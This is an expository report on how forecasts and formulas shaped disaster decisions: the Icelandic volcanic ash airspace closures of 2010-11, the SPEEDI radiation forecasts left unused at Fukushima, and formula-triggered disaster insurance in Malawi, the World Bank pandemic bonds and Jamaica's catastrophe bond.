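Airlines thought the closure was excessive. AVweb's *Icelandic Volcano's Ash Cloud Impact, By The Numbers* reports that the CAA was criticised as overcautious and that IATA believed earlier testing could have reopened some airspace sooner. Mechanical engineers, who had no ticket sales at stake, reached a similar conclusion. The Engineer's *Test flights could avoid volcanic ash disruptions* summarises their argument that the disruption would have been less severe if people had collected and shared data faster.

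A study by the universities of Copenhagen and Iceland found that the ash in European airspace had been a serious hazard to aircraft. EarthSky's *Volcano shuts down air traffic* presents this as vindicating the officials who closed it. The study is good evidence against the claim that there was no danger, but it does less to settle how much ash aircraft could safely fly through, which regulators and engine makers were debating by the weekend.

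The engine makers' later conduct is better evidence for caution. Clarkson says that by 2012 they wanted to drop the 2010 concentrations and go back to avoiding any ash that a pilot could see or a satellite could detect. His chart labels the 2-milligram limit "a number agreed in 2010". In 2024, Rolls-Royce still had only ten real encounters with volcanic ash suitable for quantitative analysis. The agreed limit may well have been safe, but nobody had much data to show it in April 2010.

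On 15 April the regulators had little choice. They had two famous near-disasters, advice from every manufacturer to avoid ash, and no figure for a safe dose of it. Waiting five days for one was defensible. The lack of a figure 28 years after the Jakarta flight is harder to defend, since agreeing on one took less than a week once planes were grounded. Either the manufacturers could have produced it much earlier, or they produced it too fast under pressure, and both may be partly true. This should have been tested before the eruption, when a test flight or an engine trial would have cost a tiny fraction of one day's closure.

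### Grímsvötn, 2011

The new system got its first real test when Grímsvötn, another Icelandic volcano, began erupting on 21 May 2011. Ash over Scotland forced airlines to cancel hundreds of flights on 24 May, but British airspace was clear by the next day, Lekic (2011) reported in *Eurocontrol*. German controllers stopped take-offs and landings at Berlin, Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck for several hours, and Eurocontrol expected no significant disruption after that.

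The 2011 eruption of Grímsvötn led to hundreds of cancelled flights, compared with 100,000 in 2010. The new ash limits do not fully explain the drop, because the eruption was already tapering off by the Wednesday. The Met Office also had to adjust its model's estimate of the share of ash that travels far, because the 5% figure carried over from Eyjafjallajökull was not right for Grímsvötn. This is an example of distribution shift in a physics-based model.

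Airlines complained again. British Airways flew a test aircraft into the red zone on the forecast chart and found no ash, according to ATC Network's *Second ash crisis is a wake-up call for Europe*. Willie Walsh, who ran the airline's parent company, wanted closures to be based on several sources of data instead of the London forecast alone. One flight is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, because an aircraft could easily pass above or below a thin layer of ash. In 2010 ground instruments had found layers only 200 to 300 metres thick where the model showed ash 1,500 metres deep. Walsh's request was still reasonable, given the errors Webster and colleagues measured.

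### From closed airspace to an ash budget

Since 2010, the decision whether to fly in ash has moved from governments towards airlines. According to Clarkson, ICAO's volcanic ash task force agreed in 2012 on the principle that an airline decides where and when to fly in ash, within a safety system that its national authority has approved. European certification rules from 2015 require engine manufacturers to establish how susceptible their engines are to ash.

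Rolls-Royce now sets its ash limit as a dose instead of a single concentration, because engine damage depends on both the concentration of ash and the length of exposure. An engine can take in 14.4 gram-seconds per cubic metre before it needs an inspection, which is equivalent to an hour at 4 milligrams per cubic metre or two hours at 2. The dose can build up over several flights. In one of Clarkson's examples, a flight that spends 79 minutes in ash of up to 2 milligrams per cubic metre uses about two thirds of the allowance. This approach is much more flexible than a map of closed airspace, but the airline has to track the accumulated dose, and its calculation depends on the forecast.

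The forecasts are changing as well. For years only the London and Toulouse centres forecast ash concentrations, which Shorey (2025), of the Met Office, says frustrated customers elsewhere. ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026) sets out the new international service, which covers only ash clouds large enough to disrupt aviation widely. London and Toulouse put it into operation on 27 November 2025, the other seven centres should follow from 26 November 2026, and ICAO expects to make it a binding standard from late 2030. For layers 5,000 feet deep and at three-hour steps, the forecasts give the probability that ash will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre at each point. Volcano observatories can now report a range for the height of the plume, so that the forecasts show users the uncertainty in the source term, which a single line on a map does not.

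The Met Office estimates that a repeat of the 2010 eruption would now cause half as much disruption, according to Travel Weekly's *Met Office unveils service to cut volcanic ash flight disruption*. The Met Office provides the service, and no eruption on that scale over Europe has tested its estimate. Someone still has to decide what chance of ash exceeding 2 milligrams per cubic metre is acceptable. The airline will usually make that decision, with the regulator's approval. It knows its engines best, but it also loses money when its aircraft are grounded.

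Airlines have to buy or write software to display the data. If the model can't reproduce how the ash is moving, a centre may decide not to publish the new forecast. It would still issue the traditional advisory, which a forecaster draws up from several sources and which shows only where the ash is.

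## The radiation forecasts that went unused at Fukushima in 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and three reactors lost their cooling. Little more than an hour after the earthquake, a government computer system called SPEEDI began forecasting where the wind would carry any radioactive material that escaped. The officials who ordered the evacuations did not use its hourly forecasts. A year earlier, European officials had relied on the same type of model to close their airspace because of volcanic ash, although that model also lacked data on how much material was being released.

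### From reactor sensors to an evacuation order

SPEEDI (the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information) belonged to the science ministry, and the Nuclear Safety Technology Center ran it. Under the official plan, sensors in the reactors would send data to a second government system, the Emergency Response Support System (ERSS), which would supply SPEEDI with the source term, an estimate of the radioactive material released. SPEEDI would combine this with the weather forecast to calculate how much radiation people nearby would receive. Officials at the Off-site Center, an emergency office about 5 kilometres from the plant, would then decide which areas to evacuate.

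The first link failed one minute after the earthquake. ICANPS's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the final report by the government's investigation committee, traces the failure to a relay device in a training building that had no emergency generator. The device should have had a battery supply, but when TEPCO, the plant's operator, installed it in November 2010, the cable was too short to reach the battery, and nobody returned to connect it. Even with battery power, the link would have failed within about two hours of the earthquake, when the government's own data line went down.

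TEPCO's plants used to send their data through head office. After an earthquake and fire at another plant in 2007, the company had each plant send its data directly to the government, so that a fault at head office could not cut off all the plants at once.

The Off-site Center failed as well. According to ICANPS's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, in its interim report, the earthquake paralysed the center's communications and kept many staff from reaching it. It also had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, although a government inspection had called for them in 2009. Staff had to leave when radiation levels rose after an explosion on 14 March.

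### A map without doses

With no source term, the operators ran SPEEDI on a placeholder release of one becquerel an hour, which is a minute amount. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay a second.) The result was still informative because, in a model like this, the dose rate at any place is proportional to the release:

dose rate = Q × w

Here Q is the amount released per hour, and w depends on the weather, the distance and the time since the release. Setting Q to one gives w for every point on the map. Officials could therefore see which towns lay in the plume's path, roughly when it would reach them, and how the towns' exposures would compare, but not whether the dose would be trivial or dangerous.

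One measurement can supply the missing scale. If the map gives a village four times the value of a town, and a monitoring car in the town measures 50 microsieverts (a unit of radiation dose to people) an hour, the dose rate in the village should be about 200 microsieverts an hour. This works only if the release is steady, but the releases at Fukushima came in bursts.

Urabe (2021), in *Lessons Learned from the Initial Response to Nuclear Disaster caused by Fukushima*, explains that if the source term was missing, Japan's guidelines advised using placeholder forecasts to plan where to take measurements. The guidelines did not settle whether officials could also use these forecasts to plan an evacuation.

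At least one forecast, produced at 6:07 a.m. on 12 March, used some of ERSS's analysis of reactor 1, according to the press report *NISA left prime minister in the dark as Fukushima crisis developed*. Neither the analysis nor the forecast reached the prime minister's office.

### The forecasts of 11 to 16 March

The hourly runs began at 4 p.m. on 11 March. ICANPS later set them beside the government's orders for the area around the plant.

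| Order | Area | Direction of the plume in the hourly forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23 | Evacuate within 3 km, stay indoors from 3 to 10 km | Out to sea all night |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, south from 13:00, west from 15:00, north-west to north from 16:00 |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuate within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea until 10:00 the next day |
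| 15 March, 11:00 | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | South-west until noon, west to north-west from 13:00 to 02:00, then south to south-east |

Officials could also request forecasts for particular events. In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Chino compared several of these forecasts with readings that Fukushima prefecture published in September 2012. He works for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which developed SPEEDI, so he had reason to hope it had performed well. But he gives times and places that others can check, and he also reports failures.

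On 12 March engineers were preparing to vent gas from reactor 1 to relieve the pressure inside. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the regulator, requested a SPEEDI forecast and received it by 13:42. The release probably began at about 14:30. At 15:00, while people living nearby were still evacuating, a monitoring post 5.6 kilometres to the north-west recorded 1,590 microsieverts an hour. SPEEDI had predicted a rise in roughly that area.

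The reactor building exploded at 15:36, and NISA had a second forecast by 16:49. Someone had set the start of the release to 17:00, and Chino could not find out why. The forecast nevertheless showed the release heading towards the town of Namie, where radiation levels rose at about 17:00, and the city of Minamisoma, where they rose two or three hours later.

The most important forecast came on 15 March. Workers heard an explosion at about 6 a.m., and by 6:51 NISA had a map of where radioactive iodine would settle over the 24 hours from 9 a.m. It showed the contamination that would form north-west of the plant that evening. The Off-site Center had already received a forecast at 2:32 a.m. that showed radiation rising to the south in the morning and to the north-west in the evening.

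By its own account, the science ministry did use SPEEDI's forecasts to send a monitoring team straight to the area of high radiation in the north-west. That evening one of the ministry's cars measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie, enough for a person outdoors to receive the usual annual limit for the public in about three hours.

### Who received them

Japan's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists SPEEDI terminals at the science ministry, NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission (an advisory body), the local emergency headquarters and the prefecture. According to ICANPS, the hourly maps did not show actual doses, so none of these bodies used them to discuss evacuation or considered publishing them.

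With the Off-site Center out of action, the decisions moved to the prime minister's office. Ministers met advisers and TEPCO executives in a small room above the basement crisis centre, and later on the fifth floor. Officials from other ministries worked in the crisis centre and did not fully know what the ministers were discussing. ICANPS's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* adds that nobody asked the science ministry's leaders to attend, and nobody at the meetings mentioned SPEEDI. In The Japan Times' *Crisis center kept in dark on SPEEDI data* (2011), Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, says a fax of the forecasts arrived in the early hours of 12 March but reached neither him nor Prime Minister Naoto Kan.

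Better communication might not have been enough, because many of the people responsible believed that SPEEDI was useless for evacuation once ERSS had failed. They had learned from the plan to expect forecasts that included a dose, so they disregarded those that did not.

### Circles instead of plumes

The ministers set circular evacuation zones around the plant. They first chose a radius of 3 kilometres because an IAEA document recommended precautionary action within that distance and Japan's evacuation drills had used it. They also feared that a larger zone would cause traffic jams and trap the people closest to the reactors. The next radius, 10 kilometres, was the limit of the emergency planning zone in the national guidelines. They doubled the radius to 20 kilometres after the explosion on 12 March because they did not know what kind of explosion it was.

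On 15 March officials considered evacuating everyone within 30 kilometres of the plant. That would have meant moving another 150,000 people over several days, and some of them might have been on the road during a large release. Officials instead told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors.

Officials can announce a circular evacuation zone in one sentence, and it covers every wind direction, which is useful if a release may last for days. But the orders told people only to leave the zone, without saying which way to go, and a plume can spread beyond 20 kilometres.

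Namie's town hall and the residents closest to the plant had first moved to an outlying part of the town. On the morning of 15 March, the mayor decided that this area was also too dangerous and sent people to Nihonmatsu, a city about 50 kilometres from the plant. ICANPS found that their route followed the spread of radioactive material. Those who left after about 3 p.m. probably travelled in the same direction as the plume, as did many people from Minamisoma. Bellona (2011), an environmental group, reported that nobody knew how much radiation people in the plume's path had received.

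The forecast of 6:51 that morning could have helped the mayor. The hourly maps, as they came in, showed the plume heading south-west until noon and north-west from 1 p.m. With this, he could have hurried people out before midday, kept them indoors until the wind changed, or sent them another way.

### Why the public waited until 23 March

Reporters asked the science ministry for the forecasts on 15 March. Its leaders then looked at a forecast that assumed all the radioactive material in the reactors had escaped at once, which had not happened. *ministry hid data on fallout from public* (The Japan Times, 2012) quotes an internal document recording a decision that the forecast "could by no means be released to the public". But ICANPS interviewed people who were there and found that the leaders made no concrete decision about publication that day. Its interim report had quoted a participant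 who feared causing unnecessary confusion, but the committee withdrew the passage after others effectively denied that anyone had said this.

The document is dated four days after the meeting, so it may record how officials later understood the decision. The ministry did not publish the maps. Seiki Soramoto, a lawmaker and former nuclear engineer who advised Kan, told Bellona that the prime minister's office had hidden them.

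Responsibility for SPEEDI became even less clear the next day, when Edano gave the Nuclear Safety Commission the job of evaluating radiation measurements without mentioning the system. The science ministry took the job to include SPEEDI and sent its two SPEEDI operators to the commission. The commission started running forecasts but did not think it had taken over the system.

American officials saw some of the data before the Japanese public did. Emails held by the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2011) show that the Nuclear Safety Technology Center sent SPEEDI data on 20 March and that the American embassy in Tokyo forwarded it within minutes. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission published its first SPEEDI result on 23 March. The other forecasts followed by 3 May, after Edano overruled a plan to release only some of them. According to the press report *Science ministry admits failings in handling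 of SPEEDI data*, the science ministry later conceded that it should have considered briefing the rest of the government in the first days.

### Would the forecasts have helped?

Japan's inquiries disagreed about whether officials should have used SPEEDI's forecasts in the evacuations. According to Chino's summary, ICANPS and a separate independent commission concluded that they should have. The parliamentary commission found the forecasts of limited use for such decisions and wanted better emergency monitoring instead.

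The government's committee said in its interim report that the evacuation zones would presumably have been the same even if someone had mentioned SPEEDI, because the system lacked its proper inputs. The committee argued mainly that people could have chosen better times and routes to evacuate.

Chino's comparison supports SPEEDI's forecasts on direction. On 15 March the forecast plume swung clockwise from south-south-west towards the north-west, as the real one did, but about two hours late. By 8 p.m. the two plumes almost coincided. The forecast was again two to three hours late in the early hours of 16 March, and it was one to two hours late for the venting on 12 March. On the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when the air was nearly still, SPEEDI could not predict the small rises in radiation that monitoring posts recorded on several sides of the plant.

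These delays matter more than Chino allows, because until 16 March the hourly maps covered only the next two hours. A town relying on them alone might have learned of the plume only as it arrived. The maps also covered an area only 25 kilometres square, which left out most of the zone where people had been ordered to stay indoors.

The 24-hour forecasts are stronger evidence of SPEEDI's value. Errors in timing partly cancel out when the program adds up a whole day of fallout, and the 6:51 forecast came about six hours before the hourly maps began to show the plume heading north-west.

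ICANPS's reconstruction also benefits from hindsight. It combines successive hourly maps to show that people could have evacuated in an orderly way on the morning of 12 March, while the wind blew out to sea. Nobody had the later maps when the evacuation order was issued at 5:44, although officials could have requested a longer forecast. For 15 March, the committee suggests that people could have stayed indoors until about 7 a.m. the next day. Chino's readings show the plume crossing land to the south-west once more, around midday on the 16th, and then probably blowing out to sea until the 20th. Waiting would have worked well, but a 24-hour forecast could not have shown that the wind would stay favourable for so long.

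The lack of dose estimates supports the parliamentary commission's position. When buses left Futaba Hospital on 12 March, about 130 patients stayed behind, many of them bedridden, and four had died there by the 14th. Evacuation can also kill people, so a doctor deciding whether to move such patients needs to know how large the dose will be, and SPEEDI could not provide that. Namie's mayor had already decided to move his residents and needed to know when to go and which way. The placeholder forecasts were good enough for that, but he never received them.

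### Measuring instead of predicting

Acting on measurements, such as by evacuating any area where the dose rate passes a set level, requires no estimate of the radioactive release and causes fewer false alarms than using forecasts. But it works only where someone can take measurements, and it can't warn people before the radiation arrives.

Hardly any radiation measurements were available in the first days. The tsunami and power cuts disabled 23 of the prefecture's 24 monitoring posts. The science ministry's monitoring vehicles arrived on 13 March and then faced flat tyres, cracked roads and a fuel shortage. On 12 March a military helicopter landed at a sports park to collect a monitoring team, found nobody there and left after about ten minutes. The team arrived later and waited. The ministry did not measure radiation from the air until 25 March.

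American aircraft mapped the radiation between 17 and 20 March. The results went to NISA and the science ministry but not at first to the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was responsible for evaluating such data.

Chino proposes first using forecasts to time evacuations and venting and to direct monitoring teams, then using the teams' readings to correct the forecasts. The commission began something similar on 17 March. It estimated the release from the few available readings, then ran SPEEDI with that estimate. On 23 March the result suggested high thyroid doses for infants in places outside the evacuation zone, to the north-west and south.

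Kan and his advisers decided that this calculation, which assumed that a child spent 24 hours a day outdoors, did not justify enlarging the zone. They had officials measure children's thyroids instead. The survey ran from 26 to 30 March and found no child above the screening level, which corresponded to an infant thyroid dose of 100 millisieverts. This suggests that evacuating on the forecast alone would have been too cautious by that standard. But the survey took place in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate, not in Nihonmatsu, where the people of Namie had gone.

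## Disaster payments triggered by formula: Malawi, the pandemic bonds and Jamaica

Officials at Fukushima could ignore what the computer produced, but a government that insures itself by formula gives up that freedom in advance. It agrees with an insurer or a group of investors on something to measure, such as rainfall or the air pressure inside a hurricane, and on the level that triggers a payment. If the measurement reaches that level, the government is paid without having to prove any damage. Otherwise it gets nothing, however severe the disaster appears. This happened to Malawi in a drought in 2016, to the Democratic Republic of Congo in an Ebola epidemic that began in 2018, and to Jamaica in a hurricane in 2024, and only Malawi got the result changed.

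### Why governments buy cover that pays on a measurement

Ordinary insurance pays for assessed loss, so someone has to inspect the damage and agree a figure with the insurer, which can take many months after a national disaster. Index insurance, also called parametric insurance, needs only a few measurements, which a weather or health agency usually collects anyway. This leaves little to dispute, which appeals to investors as much as to governments. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) reports that Plenum Investments, a Zurich fund manager, gave the lack of uncertainty after a storm as one reason for buying part of Jamaica's 2024 bond.

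An index also limits moral hazard, the temptation to take more risks because the insurer will cover the losses. Reeves makes this point in *The wrong model for resilience* (2017), a report for the charity ActionAid that is otherwise hostile to such insurance. Farmers cannot influence rainfall, so they gain nothing by neglecting their crops.

The drawback of formula-based payments is basis risk, the chance that a payment does not match the real loss. Suppose a province buys cover that pays $10 million in any growing season with less than 300 millimetres of rain.

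| Season | Rain | What happened | Crop loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 mm | Drought throughout | $12m | $10m |
| 2 | 320 mm | Five dry weeks while the maize flowered | $12m | $0 |
| 3 | 290 mm | Little rain, but well timed | $1m | $10m |

Over three seasons the province loses $25 million and receives $20 million, but it gets nothing in the second season, when people go hungry, and a windfall in the third. In the terms used for flood warnings, the second season is a miss and the third is a false alarm. An index that tracked rain week by week would do better, but someone would have to specify when the maize flowers, and they might get it wrong.

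Malawi has experienced both kinds of failure. Reeves describes an earlier four-year scheme, supported by Britain and the World Bank, that used a single drought index averaged over the whole country. The scheme never paid out, despite droughts, because good rain in one region always kept the average above the trigger.

### The wrong maize in Malawi

For the 2015–16 growing season, Malawi bought a more elaborate policy from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with its own insurance company. ARC's program, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall estimates to calculate whether a chosen crop got enough water. Where it did not, the program uses stored data on how vulnerable the local population is to estimate how many people the drought affects, then converts that number into the cost of helping them.

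Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. In return, ARC would pay a share of any modelled cost above $58.58 million, up to $30 million. That threshold corresponded to 1.39 million people, at about $42 a person.

The president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May a government committee working with United Nations agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. Africa RiskView's estimate was 20,594 people, all in two central districts, whereas the committee's field studies found that the south had suffered most. At $42 each, helping 20,594 people would cost less than $1 million, so ARC paid nothing.

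The two counts measured somewhat different things, but that could not plausibly explain a gap of more than three hundredfold. The program used only that season's rainfall, while the committee counted everyone who would be short of food for any reason. Floods and drought had already damaged the 2015 harvest, Malawi had nearly emptied its grain reserve, and maize prices had risen more than 60% above normal.

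ARC investigated and published its findings in a press release (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The program had worked as designed, and the satellite data matched Malawi's own rain gauges. ARC and researchers from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources then surveyed households and found the error. The program was based on the assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many had switched to varieties that take 90.

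Slow-growing maize can recover from a dry spell if rain comes later, but fast-growing maize doesn't have time, and the dry spells of 2016 came at a bad moment for it. VOA reported that the slow-growing maize survived the drought, so Africa RiskView's assessment was in effect correct for a crop that most farmers had stopped planting. According to Reeves, the researchers found that 60% of the maize was the fast-growing kind, and entering this figure raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million.

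This was a foreseeable distribution shift. Reeves points out that the government and foreign donors had themselves been promoting the new seed. ARC replied that nobody had data showing the change when it set up the model. In its interim analysis, ARC gave another explanation, that the team had concentrated on making the program reproduce past droughts. A model tuned this way tends to work best for the crop people grew during those droughts.

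### A contract rewritten after the harvest

Once the program used the right maize, the policy paid $8.1 million. A response for 2 million people at $42 each would cost about $84 million, so the payment was roughly a third of the amount above the threshold. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after Malawi declared an emergency. Malawi's plan for using the insurance had assumed payment in May 2016, so that food distribution could start by August. The government put the cost of the whole response at $395 million, of which the insurance covered 2%.

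How the decision came about is disputed. A senior official told Reeves that ARC's staff had refused a review and that the government had to take its case to the board. In September a Malawian newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which sounds like bargaining. In its published reply to ActionAid, ARC denies there was any negotiation and says it corrected a wrong input, the company's members unanimously approved the amended policy, and the formula then produced the payment. ARC also told Reeves it had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. In both accounts, people changed the contract after the season it covered had ended.

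They could do so because ARC's insurance company is a mutual. Its members are the governments that buy its policies and the British and German development bodies that provided its capital, and none of them was interested only in keeping the money. The German government still said publicly that Malawi must not set a precedent for negotiating payments after the event.

That worry is reasonable. A government will demand a review if the program pays too little, but has no reason to if it pays too much. An insurer that corrects only underpayments will pay out more on average, and has to charge more. ARC's correction is easier to defend than most because it concerned a fact that a household survey could settle. Paying Malawi simply because 6.5 million people were hungry would have been harder to defend.

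ActionAid opposes insurance of this kind and would rather see the premiums spent on irrigation, welfare payments and better farming. None of the officials Reeves interviewed wanted to renew the policy, and Malawi did not buy one for the next season, but it later rejoined ARC. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024) reports a payment through ARC in August 2024, after another severe drought. ARC points to its first season, 2014–15, when Senegal, Niger and Mauritania paid $8 million in premiums between them and received $26.3 million.

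### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because donors had been slow to raise money to fight the Ebola epidemic in West Africa two years earlier. The facility had a cash window, from which a committee of donor countries could approve grants at its discretion, and an insurance window, which provided up to $425 million of cover. The Bank bought this cover in 2017 by selling bonds and similar contracts called swaps, and donors paid the premiums. If an outbreak met the conditions, investors lost some or all of their money and it went to the world's poorest countries.

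The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries the Bank serves.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the total cases.
- Cases in the countries the Bank serves were growing exponentially, as calculated by an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

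Ebola had its own thresholds, but the insurance covered only outbreaks that crossed borders. The epidemic that began in 2018 in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,000 people, according to Pakistan Today, but it stayed almost entirely inside the country, so the bonds paid nothing. Under this rule, containing an epidemic within one country also prevents a payment, however many people die there.

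The cash window did pay $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019. It paid within days of the committee's approval.

COVID-19 quickly passed the thresholds for cases and deaths. Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, reported at the time that the 12 weeks ended on 23 March 2020. Only the growth condition then remained. AIR calculated growth from two weeks of data at a time. The period from 31 March to 13 April met the condition, and AIR's report was ready on 16 April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. This was the most the bonds and swaps could pay for a coronavirus, and it consisted of all $150 million of the riskier class and one sixth of the $275 million in the safer one.

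The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) calls the facility slow and complicated because it released money only after an outbreak had caused a set number of cases and deaths in several countries. The Bank answers that the world's poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the global total, when the outbreak met the conditions for payment. It adds that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for insurance that returned $195.84 million.

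The Bank's figures show that the money was not late by the standards of the countries that received it. The figures need some caution, because a country that does little testing reports few cases. The Bank also seems to be counting from 31 March, when the growth condition first held, although nobody could confirm this until 16 days later. The last of the money did not reach the recipients until 30 September, so the slowest part of the process came after the formula had triggered the payment.

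The critics have a stronger argument about the facility's purpose. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, a page from its trustee department, says the facility was to help prevent outbreaks from becoming pandemics. An infection that doubles every week grows about four-thousandfold in 12 weeks. Insurance that pays out only after that long, and only if people have died in a second country, can help cover the costs of a pandemic but can hardly prevent one. Countries also could not spend the money on preparing, even if a neighbouring country was infected.

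The strict conditions presumably lowered the premium by sparing investors from paying for outbreaks that would have died out by themselves. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and it closed the whole facility on 30 April 2021.

### Jamaica's grid of air pressures

Jamaica pays for hurricane damage in layers. Savings cover small, frequent losses. A credit line from the Inter-American Development Bank and a policy with CCRIF, an insurance pool for Caribbean governments, cover larger losses. A catastrophe bond covers the rarest and worst storms. Investors put up $150 million for the bond in 2024, and Jamaica pays for the cover each year. If a storm meets the trigger by the end of 2027, Jamaica gets some or all of the money. Otherwise, it goes back to the investors.

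The trigger uses a storm's central pressure, the air pressure at its middle. Lower pressure usually means stronger wind. The contract divides Jamaica and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. Jamaica receives a payment only if a storm passes through a box while its central pressure is at or below that box's threshold. The payment starts at 30% of the bond and rises linearly to 100% as the pressure falls. For example, if a box paid 30% at 950 millibars and 100% at 900, a storm at 925 would trigger a payment of 65%, or $97.5 million, and a storm at 951 would trigger none.

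Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, and the government declared the whole country a disaster area. The storm crossed six of the 19 boxes without meeting the threshold in any of them, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024). An early analysis, Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, put Beryl's pressure at 959 millibars near the coast and rising. Two of the boxes on its path required 950 and 940 or lower. A neighbouring box required only 960, so a slightly different track might have triggered a payout.

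Experts disagree on how close Hurricane Beryl came to triggering a payout. Robert Muir-Wood of the risk modelling firm Moody's told Fortune that the pressure was one or two millibars too high. Meenan, of the London-based Centre for Disaster Protection, calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the pressure had been 10 millibars lower or the track 15 kilometres further north. The readings Artemis reported fit Meenan's figure better.

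### Was Beryl a miss?

*World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* (Ahmed and Rambarran, 2024) argues that the contract's rigid trigger protects investors and leaves Jamaica exposed. Ahmed and Rambarran are advisers with ties to the V20, a group of finance ministers from countries vulnerable to climate change. They propose combining "hard" triggers, such as air pressure, with "soft" ones that rest on judgement, such as a declared state of emergency. The World Bank already does this in a credit line for disasters.

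Meenan replies that Beryl was not severe enough to warrant a payment from the bond. The bond's modellers expected it to pay about once in 42 years, and Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm of the past 25 years relative to national income. It cost the government somewhere between $85 million and $200 million, which the other layers of funding could cover. CCRIF paid about $27 million, and Jamaica apparently did not need to draw on the $207 million available from the credit line.

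The government did not complain either. In the Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024), issued that week, the minister says that the bond is for a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane that makes landfall, and that not every layer was designed to pay for every storm. He had reasons to defend a contract he had signed two months earlier, but his description matches the terms, and Meenan's figures support it. Beryl did a great deal of damage but fell outside the cover Jamaica had bought. Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Fortune that the parameter is the substance of the contract, not its fine print.

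The stronger complaint is that the bonds are expensive. Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* gives the modelled average loss to investors as 1.5% of the bond a year, and the margin they received as 7%. Jamaica therefore paid $10.5 million a year for cover that the modellers expected to return an average of $2.25 million a year. Donors had paid for Jamaica's previous bond, which cost much less per dollar of cover. A country that could not borrow or save enough for the worst case might still accept the 2024 terms, but a fund that can absorb such losses itself would not.

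Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, fifteen months after Beryl. Its central pressure was 892 millibars at landfall and still about 921 when it left the north coast. The bond's payout depends on measurements of the storm, not forecasts. AIR Worldwide, again acting as the outside calculation firm, confirmed nine days after landfall that Jamaica was due the full $150 million, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The money had arrived by December, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* reports.

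### What discretion would have cost

| | Malawi's drought policy | Pandemic bonds | Jamaica's bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the loss | A mutual insurer and its reinsurers | Investors | Investors |
| Could people change a result? | Yes, by amending the policy | No, but a separate cash fund could pay | No |
| Time to a decision to pay | About six months from the food assessment | 16 days from the start of the decisive fortnight | Nine days from landfall |
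| Amount | $8.1m | $195.84m | $150m |

Investors in the bonds could rely on an outside firm to apply the formula to published data, and neither the World Bank nor the insured countries could overrule the firm. Jamaica's bond uses the storm track that American forecasters update as they work. Artemis notes that some older bonds waited weeks for a revised track. Using the first version saves time, but probably leaves no chance to correct it.

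By a rough calculation, a trigger that paid out more easily would have cost Jamaica much more. Storms as costly as Beryl come about once in five years, so paying the bond's minimum of $45 million for each one would average $9 million a year, four times what the modellers expected the whole bond to pay. Even if investors wanted no profit on the extra risk, Jamaica's annual bill would nearly double, from $10.5 million to $19.5 million. Jamaica would do better to put the extra money into its own disaster fund, where it stays if no storm comes. Even the Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay despite devastation* (2024), a critical account, accepts that countries have to choose between a cheaper bond and a likelier payment.

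Soft triggers suit a credit line better than a bond. The borrower repays a credit line, so the lender loses little if a payment was not strictly necessary, whereas a bond investor loses the capital when the bond pays out.

Discretionary payments can be fast. The pandemic facility's cash window paid out for Ebola within days of approval, because donors had already provided the money and a committee had the authority to spend it. Malawi's review took months because ARC had no procedure for one and first had to find out what was wrong. A household survey before the season would have cost the same and caused no delay. Reeves suggests a reserve fund and a review process for cases in which the model clearly misses a disaster, as some insurance schemes for individual farmers have. Payments under the formula would still be fast, and discretionary payments would be limited to the size of the fund.

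### Changes by 2026

ARC says it now takes extra steps with each country to verify the information entered into Africa RiskView before the policy starts. These checks address the 2016 error, but not rising food prices or the after-effects of an earlier bad harvest, which the program also left out.

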